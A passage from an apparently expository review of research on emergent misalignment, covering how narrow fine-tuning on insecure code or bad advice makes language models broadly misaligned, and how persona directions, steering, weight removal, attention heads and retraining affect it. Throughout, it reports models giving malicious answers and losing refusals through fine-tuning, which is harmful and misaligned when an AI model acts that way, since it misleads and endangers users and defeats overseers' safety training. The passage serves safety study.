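$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each λ is the variance between personas along one direction. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one of them has nine times the variance of each of the others, the ratio falls to about 1.7. Moving every persona by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so a uniform shift towards a darker character could not lower it.

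They gave 1,000 persona descriptions to the three versions of Qwen3-235B. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code version than in the original, and about 3.5% lower in the control. But across all 94 layers, the average difference between the two trained versions was only half a percentage point. Qwen3-235B was also a poor choice of model, because even harmless training damaged it badly. The control's coherence on open-ended questions fell from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100, lower than that of the insecure-code version.

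Other researchers reported the opposite result in an August 2026 blog post. They compared models from several families before and after narrow fine-tuning, using 48 to 200 roles per family. The participation ratio rose in every fine-tuned model, including the controls that had not become misaligned. The two measurements differ in ways that could affect the result. Costa and Vicente recorded activations at the end of each persona description, before the model had written anything, and found their clearest effect in the last layers. The other researchers averaged activations over text that the models wrote in character, and used smaller models. But in both studies, harmless fine-tuning also changed the number of dimensions, so neither a rise nor a fall reliably indicates that a model has become misaligned.

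### Every role getting worse, or the default role changing

The blog post also separates two changes that a test of the Assistant alone would confuse. If a model's behaviour depends mainly on the role it is playing, then

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{context})\,P(\text{behaviour} \mid r)$$

where *r* is a role. Fine-tuning can make behaviour within each role worse, or it can change which role the model adopts by default.

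Suppose a model answers as a harmless assistant 99% of the time and as a villain 1% of the time, and the villain's answers are harmful 80% of the time. Then 0.8% of all answers are harmful. If fine-tuning makes the villain appear 25% of the time, the rate rises to 20%. It also rises to 20% if the villain still appears 1% of the time but the assistant starts giving harmful answers 19.4% of the time. To tell these cases apart, researchers can ask the model to play a third character, such as a nurse. The nurse's answers should stay the same if only the default role has changed, and get worse if every role has deteriorated.

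Persona switching is a claim about the model's default role. If fine-tuning made every role worse, damage to something they all share would be a more natural explanation, and component pruning could cause such damage.

The blog post reports signs of both. Most of the change in activations was a single shift common to all the roles. But the aligned control shifted in the same way, so this shift cannot by itself make a model misaligned. How much further the assistant role moved than the typical role was a better indicator, and within each family the models with the largest difference were the most misaligned. Misalignment in the other roles was not significantly correlated with misalignment in the default role. These two results favour a change of default role as the explanation.

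The steering results support the opposite conclusion. Subtracting the common shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models, and worked better than subtracting the assistant's additional movement. Each family also had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only the Qwen family had enough for a test of statistical significance. Asking a model to play a role such as a nurse may also make it behave better than it otherwise would, so the scores for individual roles could understate the damage.

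### When training makes use of the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method strongly affected how often narrowly trained models gave misaligned answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and both methods taught the model to write insecure code. Over four runs of each, 3.4% of the LoRA models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of the fully fine-tuned models' answers. If narrow training changes a model's character because the model treats the data as evidence about their author, the method should matter little as long as the model learns the task.

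LoRA moved the model's activations towards a persona direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and full fine-tuning moved them away from it. The movement away is weak evidence about the effect of the insecure code, because full fine-tuning on secure code also caused it. When Drake and Eberstadt measured activations on a separate set of texts, LoRA's movement changed direction. It had moved the model slightly away, though still less than full fine-tuning had.

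Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to capacity. A small LoRA update has little room to learn a new skill, so it relies on the existing persona, which is already somewhat inclined to write insecure code. Full fine-tuning has enough room to build the skill separately. As this account predicts, misalignment fell from 10.4% with the smallest LoRA update they tried (rank 1) to 1.3% with the largest (rank 64). However, full fine-tuning ended with a higher training error than LoRA, which is surprising if full fine-tuning was a better way to learn the task.

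Training on bad medical advice caused misalignment in 25% of answers with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that learning such advice takes a model close to general misalignment however much capacity it has. They also don't expect full fine-tuning on insecure code to be safe in other models. Costa and Vicente's GPT-4o models, which they describe as trained on full weights, did become misaligned. Still, the Qwen result is a problem for the simplest inference account, in which the same examples should be the same evidence about their author whichever parameters training can change.

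### Why pushing against a persona can strengthen it

Intervening on the persona direction during training has produced opposite results. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned their seven-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the direction, and misalignment roughly doubled. In the same experiment on their 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% over three runs. But they reduced misalignment when they removed a single direction while training on insecure code with LoRA. Nadaf removed a whole persona subspace during training on financial advice, and no misaligned answers remained.

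They attribute the difference to the data. The persona is a shortcut to producing insecure code, and the model can learn another solution if that shortcut is blocked. But the persona is part of the solution for bad medical advice, so training counteracts anything that opposes it. Nadaf's result doesn't fit this explanation well, because risky financial advice is as openly harmful as bad medical advice. However, Nadaf's model also failed to learn the financial advice, which makes it hard to tell how well the explanation fits.

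The type of intervention may matter more than the kind of data. Training can compensate for steering by writing more along the persona direction, but this has no effect when researchers remove the direction. That would explain all three results even if the kind of data made no difference. A direct test would apply both interventions while fine-tuning the same model on the same medical advice.

Drake and Eberstadt also tried steering towards the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code. Afterwards, 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned, the same as without steering. They take this to mean that pushing a model along one direction cannot install the persona. But Chen and colleagues' preventative steering relies on the fact that steering a model towards a trait during training does not install that trait.

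### How robust the effect is

All of these experiments assume that emergent misalignment is a stable effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned this in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tested it throughout on the eight standard questions. Misalignment rose sharply in the first stage, dropped within forty examples of safe advice, and stayed low even when the risky advice returned.

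The apparent immunity came from the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the model became misaligned again in the third stage. They conclude that earlier work may have overestimated how robust emergent misalignment is. Their results support a narrower claim, since they did reproduce the initial misalignment and only what happened afterward depended on answer length. They also used a single model and focused on one dataset. Still, a model's character should not depend on whether the safe answers were long or short, and few of the other experiments control for length.

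Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden change in the direction of the LoRA weights during training, which earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw one at about step 200, but the model's behaviour did not change at that point. The weights kept changing direction in later stages, whether the model was getting better or worse.

Other replication attempts have found a weaker effect than Betley's team did. Nadaf describes a 2025 study by Dickson in which well under 1% of open models' answers were misaligned, though this was still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, which roughly doubled how often it wrote such code. But only 1.7% of its other answers were misaligned, against 0.5% in the comparison, and the difference could be chance. One of their five LoRA runs on Qwen produced no misalignment.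 Such low rates make the model's character harder to study because there are few misaligned answers to compare.

Rao and colleagues also tested their models on StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model helps with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but their responses to harmful requests had hardly changed. A villainous character that volunteers harmful advice should be at least as willing to give dangerous help when asked. Either the new character kept the old one's refusals, or refusal depends on something other than character.

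## Experiments that look for both damaged components and a changed persona

A model can give malicious advice and still refuse harmful requests. When a model does stop refusing, the point at which refusal fails may indicate what the training did. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides refusal into three stages. The model first recognises that a request is harmful and turns this into a signal to refuse. It then begins its answer with a word such as "Sorry", and finally completes the refusal without giving the requested help.

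Leong and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers and another to adopt a new identity. Both lost their refusals to a similar degree, with average harmfulness rising from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale. The comparison is useful because the identity training deliberately changed the model's character, so its effects inside the network are an example of what persona switching can look like.

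### Where refusal breaks down

To test whether each model still recognised harm, Leong and colleagues used a probe, a simple formula that estimates one property from a model's activations. At each layer, they computed a direction for harmfulness much as for a persona vector, by subtracting the original model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The probe multiplies a new request's activation by this direction and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning more harmful. They applied the same probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

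Suppose the original model's activations average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so the direction is (2, 0). If fine-tuning moves only the harmful average, to (1.2, 1), the probe can barely separate the two groups. If it moves the averages to (3, 4) and (1, 4), the activations have changed a lot, but the probe works as well as before.

| Stage | Trained on harmful answers | Given a new identity |
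|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Signal clear from about layer 14, but much weaker after layer 19 | Signal about as clear as in the original model |
| Beginning a refusal | Scores of typical opening words fall by 7.0 on average | Scores fall by 3.9 on average |
| Completing a refusal | Impaired | More impaired |

The scores in the middle row are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. If a word's score falls by 7.0, its odds relative to a word whose score stays the same fall by a factor of about 1,100. If the score falls by 3.9, the factor is about 49.

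Training on harmful answers looks more like damage to a component. The middle layers still carried a signal of harm, but the upper layers stopped passing it on. Leong and colleagues trace part of the failure to roughly layers 18 to 23, which contributed less to refusal words than before. The signal did not fade in the model with the new identity, which also complied. This is evidence against the idea that the signal fades in any model about to comply because the upper layers mostly prepare the next word.

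The identity training looks more like a change of persona. It moved the activations for harmful and harmless requests by similar distances, whereas training on harmful answers moved the activations for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones. Leong and colleagues conclude that the identity shift was at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Similar distances alone don't prove this, since both groups could have moved equally far along that direction. If they had, the probe's fixed cut-off would probably have misclassified many requests, but its accuracy stayed close to that for the original model.

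In the third stage, the researchers forced each model to begin with part of a refusal and let it continue. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the fine-tuned models still produced unsafe text about half as often as they did with no forced opening. The model with the new identity did worse than the one trained on harmful answers. Perhaps it abandoned the refusal because its new persona would never have begun one, or perhaps the training had damaged a separate ability to finish refusals. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one model from 2023.

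Harmless fine-tuning also seems to leave models able to recognize harmful requests. Cao and colleagues built harmfulness probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to the 138 versions trained on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well in every fine-tuned version as in its original model, even in versions that complied with most harmful requests. An inability to recognize harmful requests therefore does not explain why these models stopped refusing them.

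This is a problem for any version of component pruning in which the lost component detects harm. It is less of a problem if the damage lies between detecting harm and beginning a refusal, because a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and later layers may no longer use it. The choice of layer also matters, because a probe in the middle layers of Leong's models would have found both versions intact.

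### Restoring a feature of the ordinary Assistant

Most searches for persona directions have looked for features that become more active in misaligned models, such as the toxic persona feature, but component pruning suggests looking for features that become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, reports a search for these in GPT-4o. Using the same sparse autoencoder as before, the researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most after training on bad advice and steered the misaligned models with each one separately.

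Many of these features made the models better aligned. Of the ten most effective, seven relate to answering questions, explaining things or giving advice. The most effective feature was also the one whose activity had fallen furthest. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model, while steering with the other effective features made the models less coherent.

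OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature, and several observations support the name. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and "you" in a user's message. Adding it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it makes them creative, abstract and whimsical.

Many of the features that were best at restoring alignment had only a limited effect when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. If the misaligned models had simply lost features that kept the original well behaved, suppressing those features should have made it misbehave. The misaligned persona features had effects in both models: activating them made the original misbehave, and suppressing them in the misaligned models restored alignment. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned persona features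 as actively driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

An invented example shows how this asymmetry could arise. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its drive towards malice exceeds its protection. The original model has a drive of 0 and a protection of 3, so it doesn't misbehave even when all its protection is removed. After fine-tuning, the drive is 2 and the protection is 1, so the model misbehaves. Either raising the protection back to 3 or removing the drive would stop this. On this account, the model lost a protective component, but it would not have misbehaved without also gaining a drive towards malice.

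The mixture of characters described earlier gives another explanation. Suppose the original model answers as the Assistant 98.99% of the time, as various harmless characters 1% of the time and as a villain 0.01% of the time. If researchers suppress the Assistant completely and the others keep their relative weights, the villain gives only about 1% of answers and harmless characters give the rest, which would fit the whimsical answers OpenAI observed. For the villain to become common, training on bad advice would also have to favour it over the harmless characters. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one, but has not tested this with personas that are not misaligned.

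I expect a lost component and a lost persona to affect individual values differently, but these experiments scored only misalignment. A model that had lost its concern for animals without becoming malicious might not be scored as misaligned. A better test would suppress the assistant feature in the original model and then measure refusal, honesty and concern for animals separately. It would also suppress several features together, because fine-tuning weakened many at once and the others may compensate when only one is suppressed.

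### The same pattern in four open models

Vetter and colleagues looked for both damaged components and a changed persona in one Llama, one Qwen and two Gemma models. They trained versions of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and compared them with versions trained on good advice about the same subject. This works better than comparing them with the original model, because changes that come from training on a lot of medical text, for example, mostly cancel out. The versions trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for the versions trained on good advice.

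Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while those related to refusal, responding to a crisis, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. But most of the features that changed substantially had no obvious connection to alignment, and those that changed most were not the best at controlling it. The researchers picked about 30 features per model that looked relevant, and a fifth of them could make a well-behaved version of the model misaligned. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did.

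Restoring a single weakened feature could reverse most of the misalignment. The table shows the results for the models trained on medical advice.

| Model | Restored feature | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Assistant role-claims | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Safety consent warning | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Polite uncertainty markers | 27.50% | 1.25% |

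The Gemma result is the most interesting of these because restoring polite uncertainty, which is a way of speaking and hardly a moral value, almost eliminated the malicious answers. A cautious manner might be part of the Assistant's character, so that restoring it also restores the other traits. It might instead be a shared component that supports careful answers on every subject, like the one in the invented example of four falling scores. The feature names are only approximate, since they are based on descriptions that language models wrote.

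Vetter and colleagues tested whether steering with their random features could cause misalignment, but not whether it could reduce it. Some of the improvement might therefore come from adding any strong direction to a misaligned model. They also do not report suppressing the safety features in a well-behaved model, so it is unclear whether the asymmetry in GPT-4o also holds in open models.

Their results count against the idea of a single evil persona. Three of the Gemma 2 features could each cause misalignment in more than 30% of answers, but in response to the same prompt, one produced declarations of personal power, another strict views on gender, and the third calls for collective action. The feature that was best at causing misalignment was also not always the best at removing it. Fine-tuning and steering may have produced misalignment through different mechanisms.

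To see what the harmful features might represent, the researchers searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most. Recurring subjects included villainous characters and domination. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 on questions and answers generated from such documents, as many as 10.42% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 3.96% when the documents were chosen at random. This supports a link between emergent misalignment and characters in human writing, but the documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' training data.

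### Choosing weights to remove before training

Features describe activations, so restoring one does not identify the parameters that fine-tuning changed. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used targeted weight removal instead. They adapted the importance score that Wei and colleagues had used to find weights behind refusal, but kept its sign:

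$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting a set of harmful answers. Setting *w* to zero changes this error by about −*I*(*w*). If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.02, the score is −0.01 and removing the weight raises the error by about 0.01. A negative score therefore means that the weight helps the model produce the harmful answers, and a positive score means that it helps suppress them. Without the sign, the method would mix the two kinds of weight.

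Some weights that help with harmful answers also help with everything else, so the researchers scored every weight again on ordinary instructions. This time they ignored the sign, in order to protect any weight with a large effect. They then removed

$$S = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{general}}(p)$$

which is the top fraction *q* of weights for harmful answers, minus any that are also in the top fraction *p* for general ability. In one of their Llama experiments, *q* was 0.0001 and *p* was 0.001. In a model with a million weights, that would give 100 candidates and 1,000 protected weights. If 30 weights were on both lists, the researchers would remove the other 70.

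Orgad and colleagues first used the method on compliance with harmful requests. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters sharply reduced compliance in Llama and Qwen models, even after they had disabled refusal. Removing weights chosen using one type of harmful request, such as requests for malware, also reduced compliance with other types, such as requests for hate speech.

Several controls suggest that the choice of weights mattered. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. Removing the next weights in the ranking had some effect, but less than removing the top ones. When the researchers tried to remove the ability to recall facts, harmful compliance declined roughly in step with recall. The method therefore cannot cleanly isolate every ability, which makes the separation it found for harmful compliance more informative.

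The separation was still incomplete. After the removal, the Llama model refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. Some of the removed weights had probably been suppressing refusals as well as supporting harmful answers.

### Preventing misalignment from spreading

Orgad and colleagues tested emergent misalignment using bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one domain, had it answer another 1,000 questions, and used these answers to choose which weights to remove. They then removed those weights from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. They counted misaligned answers as emergent misalignment only if the answers were outside the training domain, so bad advice about money did not count for a model trained on financial advice.

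Removing the chosen weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and all three domains, while removing random weights did not. In most cases, removing weights chosen from one domain also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. This transfer is better evidence than the results within a domain, because the researchers had picked the number of weights to remove that gave the lowest misalignment after training on the same domain.

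The models also learned the narrow behaviour as well as they did without the removal. Orgad and colleagues checked this on the questions they had used to choose the weights, where the removal should have had its greatest effect. So a general failure of training cannot explain this result, although it could have explained Nadaf's. The result also counts against Nadaf's suggestion that reckless advice and broad misalignment belong to a single, indivisible disposition.

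The weights that Orgad and colleagues found support misbehaviour, not honesty or kindness, and removing them before the harmful training helped the model keep its good behaviour. The result is therefore not evidence of component pruning, even though a small set of weights has a large effect on the model's values.

Persona switching can explain this if the weights help the model express a misaligned character on any subject. Without those weights, the model might learn to give reckless medical advice as a separate skill and remain the ordinary Assistant on other subjects. But the weights might carry only a general tendency to give harmful answers, which is much less than a full character. The researchers did not test whether removing the weights also changed the model's description of itself, its sense of humour or its willingness to accept correction.

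Component pruning could still play a part. Training may normally fit bad advice by changing weights that also disturb honesty. If so, removing the misbehaviour weights might lead training to change other weights that don't affect honesty. To test this, researchers could identify the weights that support honesty in the original model and compare how much training changes them with and without the removal.

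Removing weights sometimes reduced general ability too. Qwen2.5-14B became significantly worse at coding when the researchers removed the weights chosen using the sports advice dataset. They did not test emergent misalignment from insecure code, the dataset that most clearly shows how training on a narrow fault can affect unrelated behavior.

### Why refusal and malice can fail separately

Orgad and colleagues also removed the weights behind harmful compliance and then trained the models on bad advice. They summarise the result as no reduction in emergent misalignment, but their detailed results occasionally show one, much smaller than the reduction from removing weights chosen for emergent misalignment. A model's ability to help with a harmful request therefore seems to depend on largely different weights from its tendency to give malicious answers to innocent questions. This fits Betley's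 model, which gave malicious advice but refused to help with napalm.

Removing the harmful-compliance weights did reduce the loss of refusal caused by harmless training. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions that Qi and colleagues also used, the models had the following harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | All weights present | Harmful-compliance weights removed |
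|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.224 | 0.153 |

Harmless training can still weaken refusal in these models, but they are less able to give a harmful answer when it does. A low harmfulness score therefore doesn't prove that a value has survived.

Refusal looks more like a component than harmful compliance does. In all three models, removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as removing them from every layer. No similarly narrow range of layers worked for harmful compliance. This shows that a value can depend on a fairly small part of a network, as the component-pruning explanation requires, but not that fine-tuning damages that part.

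The individual weights are harder to identify. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal with two methods, one of which removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. They report almost no overlap between the two sets (0.02% in the Llama model). This low figure may not be evidence that refusal lacks a fixed set of weights. If they calculated it as a share of the combined set, as they do elsewhere, it could not exceed about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one.

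### Whether misaligned models use the same attention heads

If training on different subjects produces misalignment through a shared mechanism, the resulting models may rely on the same parts of the network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) examined attention heads to test this. Attention heads are the units that carry information from one position in a text to another. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

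For each fine-tuned copy, the researchers found the direction that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones at layer 23. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this shifted the original's activations in the misaligned direction. Of 368 heads, three were among the five that produced the largest shifts in all three copies. Choosing each copy's top five at random would give an expected overlap of about 0.001 heads across all three.

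All three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written, so similarities in the wording could partly explain why the copies agreed on the same heads. The more important test was whether the heads affected what the models wrote. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those the original model would have produced, and compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers.

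| Training data | Misaligned, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. Most of the misalignment in the financial and sports models therefore depended on the activity of a few heads, and these models still had enough of the components behind aligned answers to produce such answers again. This is difficult to reconcile with widespread destruction of the parameters behind good behaviour. In the medical model, the heads account for much less of the misalignment.

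Haseeb and Tahir then asked whether the three shared heads do the same job in each copy. They moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and measured how strongly the receiving model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. The effect that the transfer recovered is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

where each *S* is the receiving model's preference when its shared heads use outputs from the donor, from the original model, or from itself. The financial model's average preference was 0.013 with its own outputs and −0.107 with the original's. With the medical model's outputs it was −0.037, which recovers 0.070 of the 0.120 difference, or about 58%. Averaging the ratio over individual prompts gives 59%, the lowest of the six transfers. The highest was 119%, so the heads seem to be at least partly interchangeable.

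Shared heads fit persona switching, since different kinds of bad advice could activate the same existing character through the same heads. They would fit a shared component for harmful answers just as well. The three models also began as identical copies, and Haseeb and Tahir trained each only once and tested the replacements on nine prompts. The heads may pass on a change that begins earlier in the network, so restoring their outputs does not show which altered parameters caused the misalignment.

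## What quick recovery shows about whether a value was erased

Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads made misaligned models behave better, and a little further training often does the same. Some argue from this quick recovery that the original components must have survived fine-tuning, because rebuilding deleted components should take about as much training as building them did, and recovery often takes far less.

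The conclusion follows from the premises, but both need checking. To judge whether recovery was quick, researchers need to know how much training a similar model that never had the value would need to learn it, and few experiments include such a model. The argument also assumes that retraining is quick only when the old components survive. It might instead be quick because the behaviour is easy to learn, or because the network can produce it in another way.

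### How quickly values return

Refusal can return after very few examples. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 100 harmless examples, and ten safety examples then brought the success rate of harmful requests back to 0%. When the fine-tuning used 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that a single safety example can fully restore safety in five models, however many harmful examples the fine-tuning used.

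A rate of 0% does not prove that the old value is back, because a model that refused every request would also score 0%. Guo and colleagues found that most general ability scores stayed fairly stable during the repair, but those tests do not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

Emergent misalignment can also fade quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that OpenAI researchers repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by retraining it on secure code, and that correct health advice worked almost as well. After 35 steps of health advice with four examples each, 0.5% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.1% after secure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some kinds were still more common than in the original model after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one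 retrained on secure code. Health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment while leaving more of the tendency to write insecure code.

The roughly 140 pieces of health advice more plausibly brought back something that had survived than rebuilt deleted values about crime or power. But what survived may not have come from safety training. The same researchers tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it scored only 7% for misalignment, all from a few narrow problems. A model could therefore do well on most of these questions even if fine-tuning had destroyed everything that safety training added.

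Recovery is not always quick. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes five rounds of making a Llama 3.1 model unsafe and then trying to repair it. In the first round, repair with hh-rlhf, a public collection of human preferences between answers, lowered the model's unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63. The score then settled at about 0.77, and neither the harmful training nor the repair changed it much. Repair worked better with the dataset that had caused the harm, with its preferred and rejected answers swapped. Because different data could restore more of the lost behaviour, the poor result with hh-rlhf is weak evidence that the value was erased.

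The rapid recovery that Rao and colleagues first saw largely disappeared once they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. Some fast recoveries may therefore be due more to the length of the new answers than to any surviving value.

### Timing relearning against learning from scratch

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, made the comparison that the recovery argument requires. They trained small networks on an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the networks had to learn. Each sequence starts as one symbol, which a rule expands into two. Further rules expand each new symbol into two, giving sixteen symbols after four levels. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions at each level. The researchers trained a network on all six, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three.

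The deleted expansions' share of the network's output soon fell from half to almost nothing. But when one appeared in a text, the network still represented it almost exactly like the permitted expansions with the same meaning, and used it to predict what came next. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, η. Since each step moves a parameter by roughly η, the distance after *t* steps is about η*t* if every step goes the same way. If the steps go back and forth at random, it is only about η√*t*. Covering a distance *D* therefore takes

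$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{D^2}{\eta^2}$$

steps. A learning rate ten times lower should make the steady change ten times slower and the random one a hundred times slower. Across three learning rates, the loss of the behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of the representations followed the second. Luo and colleagues conclude that accumulated noise erased the representations, and that training had no particular tendency to remove them. An unused value could therefore disappear without weight decay or direct interference, if training went on for long enough.

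The researchers then retrained the network on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning and timed how long each level's deleted expansions took to return. For comparison, they trained an identical network from random parameters. When retraining began with the representations still intact, the upper three levels returned faster than the new network learned them. When it began after the representations had gone, only the top level returned faster, and the other three took longer than in the new network. This supports the first premise of the recovery argument, at least in a small network and a single run.

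Slow recovery was not a reliable sign of deletion. The lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn, even with its representations intact, because training first had to undo the suppression. For every level, relearning started to slow before the representations had noticeably changed.

A test with ordinary language gave similar results. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. If they brought French back before the model's representations of it began to change, the model recovered it immediately, but recovery was much harder afterwards. In this model, the representations began to change after only about a hundred steps, so we can't assume from the long delay in the grammar experiment that ordinary fine-tuning ends before anything is erased.

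### Other reasons for a quick return

The speed of recovery also depends on how rare the lost behaviour has become. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of an aligned answer. At each point in an answer, the change is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,(F_{\text{rebound}} + F_{\text{drive}})$$

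where *p* is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned. The driving force is the pull of the new data. The rebound force comes from the model's own current answers and tends to reverse whatever earlier training achieved.

Suppose one model still refuses 10% of harmful requests and another refuses 0.1%. With *p* as the refusal rate, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 for the first and about 0.001 for the second. If the forces are equal, the first model initially recovers about 90 times as fast, even if the components behind refusal are equally intact in both.

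The rebound force is stronger when a model's answers are less varied, as they often are after training on narrow data. A model that has learned one kind of bad advice may therefore return to normal quickly because its new behaviour is unstable, whether or not its old values were erased. The formula assumes small updates and a fairly stable relationship between changes on one prompt and changes on another.

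Huang and colleagues also predict that earlier alignment training leaves an imprint that makes a second round faster than the first. They report this effect for safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of a model's answers. This comes closer to supporting the recovery argument, because an imprint is something that survived. But the imprint is in the model's probabilities for the words of an aligned answer, and it might preserve the usual wording of a refusal but little of what made the model refuse.

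Refusal may also be easy to teach in the first place. Zhang, He and colleagues attribute their one-example repair to the safety gradient lying in only a few directions. If they are right, refusal might also have taken little training to learn originally. We can't tell from Guo and colleagues' experiment, because the Llama model they trained on the smaller of their two safety datasets, which had 256 examples, already resisted about 94% of harmful requests before that training.

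### A refusal signal that loses near the output

Guo and colleagues have better evidence that refusal survived, because they looked inside the model after it had stopped refusing. Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, and the network converts the last layer's list into a score for every possible next word. The researchers applied the same conversion to the lists from earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. At each layer ℓ they computed

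$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(t)$$

where *z*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*t*) is the score of word *t*, *R* is a set of words typical of refusals and *C* a set typical of compliance. If the best refusal word scores 14 and the best compliance word scores 11, the margin is 3 and refusal is winning.

Before the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. In the invented example, refusal might now score 13, only one point lower than before, but the model complies because compliance scores 16.

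This readout is only a correlation, so the researchers also swapped activations between the two versions of the model. They gave both the same harmful request, copied one layer's activation from the safe version into the fine-tuned one just before it wrote its first word, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{swapped}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{safe}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

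If the safe version's final margin were 5, a swap that moved the other version's margin from −3 to 1 would close half the gap, so its effect would be one half. Swapping the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse swap made the safe version favour compliance.

Copying the last layer's activation comes close to copying the answer, because only a rescaling step and the conversion into word scores come after it. The 96.9% is therefore less informative than the weaker effect of earlier swaps. Even when the fine-tuned model received the safe version's activation partway through, its later layers moved the result back towards compliance. This places much of the change in the late layers, as Guo and colleagues propose.

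A fixed opening such as "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful answers without any retraining. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one with 10,000. The models could still complete a refusal once it had begun. But almost any language model would tend to continue an apology with a refusal, so this does not show that the models recognised the harm. Giving harmless requests the same opening would help test this, because a model that can still tell the two kinds of request apart should refuse harmless ones less often than harmful ones.

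Overall, these results favour bypassing over deletion.

### Refusal that returns by another route

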